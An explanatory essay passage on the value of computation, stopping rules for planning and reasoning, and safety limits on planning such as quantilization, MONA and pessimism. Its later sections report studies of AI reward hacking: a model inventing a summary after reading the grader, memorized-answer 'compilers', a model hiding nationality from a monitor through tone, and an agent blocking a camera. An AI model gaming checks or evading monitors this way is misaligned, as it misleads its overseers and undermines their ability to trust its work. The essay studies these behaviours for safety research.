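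*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2014) traces the problem to the imagined opponent in worst-case reasoning. A town that updates on the reading and then guards against the worst case acts as if an opponent sees the reading before choosing the probabilities, but no such opponent controls the rainfall. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) proves that free information never lowers the value such a cautious agent can guarantee if the agent can commit to a plan that ignores the information. If the agent has to act on the information, the guaranteed value can fall.

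Finding out must also leave the situation unchanged. Skyrms's example is an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check that it is dry. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) credits the economist Jack Hirshleifer with a case in which people end up worse off because of how others respond when someone acquires information.

Finally, the theorem assumes that information and thought cost nothing, whereas real planning takes time, money and energy.

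### The value of a computation

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed that an agent should stop planning when no further computation has a positive value. *Learning to select computations* (2017) summarizes their definition of the *value of computation* as the expected improvement in the decision if the agent performs a computation and continues in the best way afterwards, minus a penalty for all that thinking. A computation that can't change the agent's action, now or later, is therefore never worth performing.

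*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) analyses a small problem that shows how the rule works. Suppose a robot can take a familiar route, which succeeds half the time, or a new one whose success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. It can simulate the new route, and each simulation ends in success or failure. After s successes in n simulations, its estimate of the success rate is (s + 1)/(n + 2). The robot gains 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 0.02 points for each simulation.

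Before any simulation, both routes are worth 0.5. If the first simulation succeeds, the estimate for the new route rises to 2/3 and the robot takes it. If it fails, the estimate falls to 1/3 and the robot takes the familiar route. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the expected value after one simulation is the average of 2/3 and 1/2, or 0.583. The first simulation therefore raises the expected value by 0.083, against a penalty of 0.02 for running it.

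Suppose the first simulation succeeds. If the second failed, the estimate would return to 1/2, level with the familiar route, so the second result alone could not justify switching. But a third simulation would then be worth 0.05, or 0.03 after subtracting the 0.02 penalty for running it. The second simulation has a one in three chance of failing, so its expected gain is 0.01. This is less than its own penalty of 0.02, so the robot should stop. The calculation is the same if the first simulation fails.

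If each simulation reduced the robot's payoff by only 0.005, the third would be worth 0.045 and the chance of reaching it would be worth 0.015, so the robot should run the second. A robot that considered only the next simulation would have stopped. Hay and colleagues note that agents following this short-sighted rule tend to stop too early, because changing an agent's mind often takes more than one computation. They also prove that the rule never leads an agent to continue when the best policy would be to stop.

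The payoff lost to each simulation also limits how many can be worthwhile. Knowing the new route's exact success rate would raise the robot's expected payoff by 0.125, and each simulation lowers it by 0.02, so the robot should run no more than about six simulations on average. It can run more in a particular case. For example, if the success rate must be either 1/3 or 2/3, equal numbers of successes and failures leave the robot with the beliefs it started with, and so with the same reason to continue.

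Agents that choose computations this way have done well in games. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, report that their Othello program soundly beat a standard minimax search that used the same value estimate, and examined far fewer positions. Hay and colleagues improved on the usual method of choosing simulations in Go. The usual method has no rule for stopping, and it treats simulating a bad move as if it did as much harm as playing one, so it too rarely simulates moves that look poor at first.

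### Estimating the value with a faulty model

The robot's figure of 0.083 is right only if the simulations resemble the real route. Suppose the simulator leaves out a locked door, so the new route succeeds in half the simulations but always fails in reality. If the robot breaks ties in favour of the familiar route, it succeeds half the time without any simulation. With one simulation, it succeeds only a quarter of the time, because it takes the new route whenever the simulation succeeds. The robot expected a net gain of 0.063, but it loses 0.25 plus the cost of the simulation.

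Errors in the world model can also keep an agent planning for too long. When a search finds plans that exploit these errors, the estimated value of the best plan rises, so further planning seems worthwhile. The safe horizon has a similar weakness, because calculating it requires knowing the model's largest error.

An agent that makes many similar decisions can compare the gains it expected from planning with the gains it got, and discount its future estimates accordingly. A chess program can do this over thousands of games, but Mombasa will build only one dam on the Mwache river, so its planners can't correct their estimates this way.

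### Where to spend a limited search

Working out the value of every possible computation can take more effort than solving the original problem. Moreno-Bote and Mastrogiuseppe (2021), in *Deep imagination is a close to optimal policy for planning*, looked for a general rule for dividing a limited search between breadth (considering more options at each step) and depth (looking more steps ahead). In their example, a traveller chooses a country and then a city, and must decide which places to research before seeing any results.

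Suppose a traveler can research six places, which can be countries or cities. Half of all places add 1 to the value of the trip and half subtract 1, so a place she hasn't researched is worth 0 on average. If she researches six countries, the trip is worth 0.98 on average, because she almost always finds a good country but knows nothing about its cities. If she researches two countries and two cities in each, the trip is worth 1.36 on average, because her research helps her choose both the country and the city.

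Moreno-Bote and Mastrogiuseppe found that it is usually best to consider just two options at each step and search deeply. Searching broadly is better when good options are rare and the agent can examine only a few, but the advantage is often small. In the traveller's case, if only 10% of places are good and the rest are slightly below average, breadth and depth perform almost equally, at 0.47 and 0.48.

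The result assumes that information about distant steps is as reliable as information about the next one. If what the traveller reads about cities is worthless, researching two countries and four cities is worth at most 0.75, while researching six countries is still worth 0.98. The advice to search deeply therefore suits a planner with an accurate world model, but may not suit one whose model becomes less accurate with each step.

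### When complex inference is worth the effort

*The complexity dividend* (Tavoni, Doi and colleagues, 2019) examines when a more complex way of learning from observations is worth the effort. An observer sees noisy readings of a hidden quantity that occasionally jumps to a new value. The ideal method weighs every possible time since the last jump, so it has to remember all the readings. Simpler methods average recent readings, rely on the latest one, or ignore the readings and always predict the long-run average.

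More complex methods were always more accurate, but each increase in complexity improved accuracy by less than the one before. When the readings were very precise or very noisy, or when the measured quantity jumped often, a simple method came within 10% of the ideal method's error. Complex methods had a sizable advantage mainly when jumps were rare and the noise was moderate.

Complexity adds little in a very changeable world. If the quantity has an 80% chance of jumping at each step, even an observer who knows its present value exactly can reduce the squared error of the next prediction by only 4%, compared with always predicting the average. Complexity also adds little when readings are very precise, because the latest one already gives nearly all the information.

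In these tasks, the observer knows how noisy the readings are and how often jumps happen, so the tasks involve risk rather than deep uncertainty. A planner facing deep uncertainty doesn't know whether it is in the range where complexity is worthwhile. Tavoni and colleagues also measured the complexity of learning from data, not the amount of search over actions.

### Deadlines and effort settings

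*Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) tested language models on artificial stopping problems whose best answers can be calculated exactly. Each model saw noisy measurements of a laboratory sample and could accept it, reject it or continue working on it. Accepting a good sample scored 1, accepting a bad one scored -1 and rejecting scored 0, apart from tiny handling penalties.

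The researchers measured *decision regret*, the average gap in expected value between the best action and the model's choice. Across 1,200 decisions, thinking at low effort cut Claude Haiku 5.5's regret from 0.268 to 0.057. Most of the original regret came from asking to continue when the model should have accepted the sample because no time was left for further work, which it had to infer from the schedule. Medium and high effort brought no detectable further gain, and any change was probably no larger than about 0.02. Claude Sonnet 5.5's regret was 0.062 in its fast mode and 0.047 with thinking, a difference that could have been due to chance.

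A deadline can remove the benefit of thinking. In a second test, the system rejected the sample if no answer arrived within 2.1 seconds. Haiku's late answers would have gained about 0.25 each over rejecting, while its on-time answers gained about 0.05. Answers with more than 400 thinking tokens would have gained 0.53, but none arrived in time. Thinking therefore gained less than half as much as answering directly, although this ranking did not hold in a smaller repeat. An agent with a deadline should judge its planning only by the answers that arrive in time.

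A higher effort setting may not produce more reasoning. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) compared low, medium and high effort in two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. On arithmetic problems, the number of reasoning tokens hardly changed with effort. It changed somewhat more on tasks with longer reasoning, but it differed far more between tasks than between effort settings. Hu and Wang conclude that the setting limits how much a model may write, while training largely determines how much it writes. The limit can still matter on demanding tasks, since higher effort made the same two models respond much more safely when they had to infer a harm from a long text.

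### Reasoning past the useful point

In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) took six models' reasoning traces on mathematics, science and programming questions, cut each trace off at many points, and had the model answer 16 times from each point. On average, 64.3% of the thinking tokens came after the point of highest accuracy, and accuracy at the end of the trace was 9.03 percentage points below that peak.

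The second figure overstates the harm because the peak is the highest of many noisy measurements and is therefore subject to the optimizer's curse. If a model's true accuracy stayed at 50% throughout a trace with 32 cut-off points, the highest measurement would be about 25 points too high on average. The error is smaller when a model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. Most late steps left accuracy unchanged, which is better evidence of wasted computation than of damage.

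The useful stopping point also varied between attempts. For the same model and question, the share of tokens after the peak differed by about 20 percentage points between two traces. Guan and colleagues calculated that choosing a stopping point for each trace could therefore achieve more than setting a limit for each question. But their calculation uses the correct answers, which an agent doesn't have. They also tested one existing method for each strategy, and both fell short of the best possible result.

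Several methods try to find the stopping point without the correct answer:

- *Same Beliefs, Different Policies* (2026) subtracts a price for each token from the value of a correct answer. At a price of 0.01 per thousand tokens, another 5,000 tokens are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than five percentage points.
- *Settle* (2026) trains a model to stop once its own answer has stopped changing. This saves the tokens that the model would spend rechecking a settled answer. It isn't meant to stop the model at a right answer that it would later change, and the answer it settles on may be wrong.
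- *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) has a model give up when its estimated chance of success falls below a threshold. The theoretical guarantees assume that this estimate is perfect.

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* that models already contain a signal of when to stop, but the usual way of generating text obscures it. An agent can also choose which piece of work to do next instead of extending one line of reasoning. In *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), agents that made this choice explicitly kept improving with larger budgets, while more direct methods often levelled off.

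Developers mostly build and test such methods on questions with checkable answers, and the results may not carry over to questions without settled ones. In Bogdan's experiment, the instruction allowing unlimited reasoning scored highest of the five on arithmetic and probability questions and lowest on questions without a settled answer. A developer who chose a reasoning length by testing only on the arithmetic and probability questions would have picked the worst one for the unsettled questions.

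### Warning signs under deep uncertainty

An agent that can't trust its estimate of the value of planning can still look for signs that its model is inadequate. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes surprise from evidence that a model is wrong. One extreme observation can be very surprising and still be noise, so small errors that recur in related cases are stronger evidence. If the Mombasa river model overestimates the flow in a single year, the planners may have had bad luck, but if it does so in every dry year, the model probably leaves something out, and planning further with it will repeat the mistake.

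Even strong evidence doesn't always justify a better model. Li and colleagues calculate that a more general rule is worth its extra cost, compared with simply memorizing the exceptions, only if

n · g · H > extra cost

where n is the number of other cases it would correct, g is the average loss per step that each of them causes, and H is the number of steps left. Except at the lowest costs, the general rule becomes the more probable explanation long before paying for it becomes worthwhile.

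Language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were bad at deciding whether to spend resources on a more general rule. As failures accumulated, their predictions shifted but their decisions stayed the same. A shift in a model's predictions may therefore be a better sign that it needs a new approach than the model's own decision.

An agent might also decide when to stop by checking whether different world models lead to the same choice. The Mombasa planners could run the same search under each of their 21 climate projections. If every projection led to the expandable dam, they could stop, however much the projections disagreed about rainfall. If the projections led to different dams even after a longer search, more search would probably not settle the choice, and the planners would do better to collect data or use a decision rule that doesn't need reliable probabilities. Agreement is weaker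 evidence than disagreement, because climate models that share components can share mistakes.

Running one model several times shows only how much its answer depends on chance. If a language model recommends a different dam each time, comparing several separate attempts will probably help more than lengthening one. If it always recommends the same dam, it could still be wrong, because the runs may all contain the same error.

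An agent can also score its current plan in a second world model built from held-back data, as Jiang and colleagues did to choose a planning horizon. If the score keeps rising in the first model but has stopped rising in the second, the search is probably exploiting errors in the first, and the agent should stop planning. The Mombasa planners could do this for the river model by setting aside some of their 14 years of flow readings, but this wouldn't test the model against conditions in the 2080s, for which no readings exist.

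## Limiting planning for safety and what it costs

Since more planning can worsen an agent's choices, a developer might limit planning to make the agent safer. Whether this works depends on what is wrong with the agent. In the table, *capability* means how well the agent achieves the objective it was given, and *safety* means how well it avoids serious harm to people.

| World model | Objective | Effect of more planning on capability | Effect of more planning on safety |
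|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Sound | Rises, usually by less and less | Rises, because the agent foresees more of the harms that its objective counts |
| Faulty | Sound | Rises at first, then falls once the search favours plans that exploit model errors | Falls at about the same point, through accidents |
| Accurate | Faulty | Rises | May rise at first, then falls as the agent gives up whatever its objective leaves out |
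| Faulty | Faulty | Rises at first, then falls | Hard to predict, because model errors may hide a harmful plan or lead to a new one |

An accurate world model combined with a faulty objective is the hardest case to notice, because the agent's predictions come true and its score keeps rising. More planning makes the agent better at pursuing the wrong objective, and a better world model makes harmful plans easier to find.

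### Do more capable agents exploit faulty rewards more?

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on nine faulty objectives in four simulated settings: road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin doses for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They mainly varied the size of the agents' neural networks. With five of the nine objectives, larger networks did worse at what the designers wanted, and in four of those cases the drop was sudden.

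In one traffic task, the designers wanted short journeys but rewarded a high average speed. Agents with small networks learned to merge cars smoothly onto a highway, but agents with larger networks stopped the merging cars. The much heavier highway traffic no longer had to slow down, but the people in the stopped cars were stuck. In the COVID-19 setting, the objective ignored the political cost of restrictions. More testing gave the agent better information, but its true performance fell slightly.

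These results don't show how common the problem is, because Pan and colleagues designed the faulty objectives themselves. Larger networks didn't cause this harm with the other four objectives. In Riverraid, for example, agents rewarded for surviving without shooting flew better and scored more points with larger networks.

Later studies of language models have had mixed results. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduces eight tasks in which a model can score highly by doing something its users don't want. In one, the model has to summarize several articles, but one of the files is empty and the grading program checks only the format of the answers. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the grading program and invented a summary for the empty file.

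In four pairs of open-weight models compared before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, the training raised the rate at which models exploited the tasks by between 32% and 170%. Reasoning effort had a weaker effect. All six models tested exploited the tasks more at high effort than at low effort, but for three of them the difference could have been due to chance, and every model exploited at least one task less at higher effort.

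*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that wrote large programs. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but stronger models passed more of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues treat the gap between the two scores as a measure of reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designer would not want. The gap also includes ordinary mistakes, so it may be smaller for stronger models simply because they are better at programming. Some cases were clearly exploits, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorized answers to the visible tests. Longer searches did not close the gap, and in several settings the worst cases got worse.

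Greater capability therefore makes exploits easier to find, but it can also help an agent do the intended task. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of such experiments, it is established that models can exploit rewards, and the main uncertainty is whether they would do so under natural conditions.

### Quantilization

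Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantilizer*, an agent that doesn't always choose the highest-scoring action. It starts from a baseline, a range of actions that people trust on the whole, such as those a human might take. It ranks these actions by its objective and picks one at random from the top fraction q, so q = 0.1 means the top 10%.

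*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares choosing a plan to picking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. A random pick is probably safe, even if nobody has checked each apple. An agent that searches for the most extreme apple might find the rotten one.

A quantilizer never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as it is in the baseline. If D(a) is the baseline probability of action a, and no action has a negative cost, then

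expected cost = Σ P(a) · cost(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) · cost(a)

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, gives the same bound, at most 10 times the baseline cost for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01.

Suppose one in 1,000 of the dam designs that engineers might propose lacks a proper spillway and would cause $500 million of flood damage. The agent's objective ignores flooding, so these designs look attractively cheap. The agent's estimates of the designs' other benefits follow a normal distribution with a spread of $10 million. The table gives the worst case, in which all the dangerous designs rank near the top, in millions of dollars:

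| Method | Estimated gain over the average design | Expected flood damage | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice from the baseline | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 17.5 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 26.7 | 50 | −23.3 |
| Best of 10,000 designs | 38.5 | 500 | −461.5 |

With best-of-n sampling, the bound is n, so it weakens as the agent considers more designs. A quantilizer's bound stays at ten even if it examines thousands of designs to find where the top 10% begins. Quantilizing therefore limits how strongly the agent selects without limiting how much computation it uses.

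The bound is useful only if dangerous actions are rare in the baseline. If one in ten ordinary designs were dangerous, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 might always choose a dangerous one. The bound also weakens when the agent makes many choices in a row. If quantilizing can make each action ten times as likely as it is under the baseline, it can make a harmful sequence of three actions 1,000 times as likely.

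*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee also requires a limit on how much *better* an action can be than the objective suggests. Otherwise, large hidden benefits could cancel large hidden harms in the baseline average, and the quantilizer might select only the harms.

Carey also tested quantilizers that learned from human demonstrations of three computer games. In one, about driving a car over a hill, the faulty objective rewarded being far to the right, and an agent that fully optimized it stayed on the right-hand hill instead of heading for the finish. The quantilizers did better than full optimization in all three games. But simply imitating the demonstrations worked somewhat better than quantilizing in two of them, and in the third only a quantilizer with q = 0.01 was substantially better than imitation, so most of the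 benefit came from staying close to human behaviour.

### Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval

Some forms of reward hacking take several steps. An agent might first disable a sensor and later do something the sensor would have detected. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the later reward also reinforces the step that made it possible. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose removing this link. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, changes what an action gets credit for during training:

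- ordinary training: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …
- MONA: r₀ + approval

Here r₀ is the immediate reward, and the approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer gives it without seeing what happens next. An agent can still learn long plans this way, but only if the overseer considers each step worthwhile.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Its reward depended on whether the tests were correct and whether the program passed them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer. It earned more reward than the MONA model, but its programs did worse on a separate set of good tests.

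In another experiment, a model summarized a loan application and then decided whether to approve it using only the summary. The researchers made up the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision, and a monitor penalized any mention of it. The ordinary model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries. It described one applicant's finances favourably when she was Welsh and critically when she was English, although the figures were identical. The MONA model did not do this, and it scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

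The third was a small grid world in which an agent should push one box into a hole but can earn extra reward by blocking a camera and pushing in two. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from the original study's released data. The ordinary agent exploited the reward in 91.5% of cases. The MONA agent never did, and it behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

The method has several limits and costs:

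- **Unfamiliar strategies.** An agent can't learn a good strategy if the overseer doesn't recognize its steps as useful. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", a winning move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder.
- **Exploits in a single step.** A program can contain a list of the expected test answers, which takes no planning over several steps. MONA doesn't prevent this.
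- **The source of the approval.** When the researchers based approval on what happened after a fixed copy of the model made the loan decision, the summarizing model again learned to hide nationality in its tone.
- **Imperfect overseers.** Heath replaced the grid world's ideal overseer with a simple learned one. The agent never exploited the reward, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Training was very short, so the agent may have been too incompetent to exploit anything.

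Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for systems whose strategies people can no longer evaluate. They do not recommend it for current systems, because they think monitoring can still catch most reward hacking.

MONA limits the horizon over which training rewards an agent, not how long the agent reasons before it acts. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a general limit on the amount of optimization would probably reduce performance too much to be worthwhile, but short-horizon training need not harm performance over short periods.

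### Pessimism about the unfamiliar

A *pessimistic* agent lowers its estimate of an action when it has little evidence about it. The idea became important in *offline reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of records, such as hospital data, and can't try anything new. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) explains that such an agent needs pessimism because, if it trusts its estimates, it may choose a rarely tried action that did well only by luck.

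Suppose an agent has 100 records of one treatment with an average result of 0.6, and a single record of another with a result of 1. If it subtracts 1/√n from each average, where n is the number of records, the estimates become 0.5 and 0, so it chooses the familiar treatment. An agent that can experiment often adds 1/√n instead, as a bonus for uncertainty. The estimates are then 0.7 and 2, so it tries the unfamiliar treatment and learns more about it.

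For an agent that plans with a world model, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the general form

adjusted reward = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

where u measures how uncertain the model is about taking action a in state s, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The agent can estimate u by training several models on the same data and checking how much they disagree. Jin and colleagues prove that, with a suitable penalty, the agent's loss depends on how well the data cover the best course of action. Gaps in the data about worse actions no longer mislead it.

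Researchers now use the same principle to choose between answers from language models. Yu and colleagues, for example, penalize unusual answers. The principle reduces errors in a world model or reward model where data are scarce. It doesn't correct an objective that omits something even in familiar situations, because the agent isn't uncertain there.

Pessimism also makes an agent miss good options. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) describes a choice between an arm that gives a reward half the time and one that is missing from the data. With a large enough penalty for uncertainty, an agent always chooses the known arm, even if the other gives a reward every time. The paper's agent plans for the average reward over many plausible models, so it tries the unknown arm briefly and then keeps whichever is better.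 It loses a little reward if the unknown arm is worse and gains a lot if it is better.

On 33 standard datasets, the method performed about as well as the leading pessimistic ones. It often simulated between 64 and 512 steps, stopping earlier where its models disagreed too much. Versions with short simulations failed because they relied on overestimated values. However, the approach requires trying actions out, which is reasonable when playing a slot machine but much less so when operating a dam.

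### When a limit improves both capability and safety

A safety limit on planning makes an agent less useful when its world model and objective are both good, because the limit then only excludes better plans. When errors in the model or objective dominate, the same limit can make the agent more useful as well as safer.

In experiments on school mathematics, Yu and colleagues selected from 512 answers by weighing the reward model's score against a penalty for unusual answers. Accuracy was highest, at 81.0%, with 80% of the weight on the penalty and the rest on the score. It was 71.2% with the score alone, 76.0% with 40% of the weight on the penalty, and 79.8% with the penalty alone.

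*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a related result for robots that chose among 75 possible actions, scored by predicted safety and success. Without selection, the robots completed 43.8% of tasks safely. Choosing randomly but favoring high-scoring actions, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one, raised that rate by about 8 or 9 percentage points. Most of the gain disappeared when the preference for high scores was very weak.

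Limiting planning should help less as the scorer improves, because there are fewer errors to guard against. But no limit can fully make up for a poor scorer. Huang and colleagues prove that, for any way of choosing among a model's answers, there are problems where the loss is at least proportional to the scorer's typical error.

A moderate limit isn't always a safe compromise. Khalaf and colleagues list four ways in which true reward can respond to stronger selection: it can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. A moderate limit suits a reward that rises and then falls, but it could give the worst result if the reward falls and then rises.

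When an agent has an accurate world model but a faulty objective, whether limiting its planning trades capability for safety depends on who measures capability. In the programming experiment, MONA lowered the reward that the developers could observe but improved the programs. In the loan experiment, it lowered accuracy, but the lost accuracy had come from using nationality, which the designers had ruled out.

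### Three objections

If a limit on planning makes an agent less profitable, a company that keeps it could lose customers to a competitor that drops it. This risk is smaller where the limit also improves results, but a company has to measure the right results to notice. A company that compared programming agents only by their observed reward would reject MONA, even though MONA led to better programs. Hidden tests like those of Zhao and colleagues can correct that mistake. Where a limit makes results worse, better measurement won't remove the incentive to drop it, and companies would need a shared rule or some other outside pressure to keep it.

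Another objection is that less reasoning can remove safety checks. Extra reasoning effort helped gpt-oss-120b notice hidden harms in long texts, and Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that two Claude models exploited their tasks at least as much without reasoning as with it. These results are a good reason not to rely on shorter reasoning alone to make agents safer. The objection is weaker against the other limits. A quantilizer can reason at length about how to rank actions, MONA doesn't restrict reasoning before an action, and pessimism usually takes extra computation. A developer can also limit the search for high-scoring plans while leaving the agent enough time to check the chosen plan for harm.

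An agent that only has to find a good enough plan could still build or hire a maximizer to find one. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will rarely do so if handing over the decision is very unusual in its baseline. If one in 10,000 baseline actions hands the task to a maximizer, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does so in at most one in 1,000 choices. But this protection disappears if such tools become ordinary, because once engineers use them for one task in ten, the bound allows the quantilizer to use them every time.

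MONA has a similar gap, because a single call to a powerful tool counts as one step however much planning the tool does. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate. If an agent can call such a tool, the overseer would have to examine the plan the tool returns before the agent acts on it, not just approve the call.
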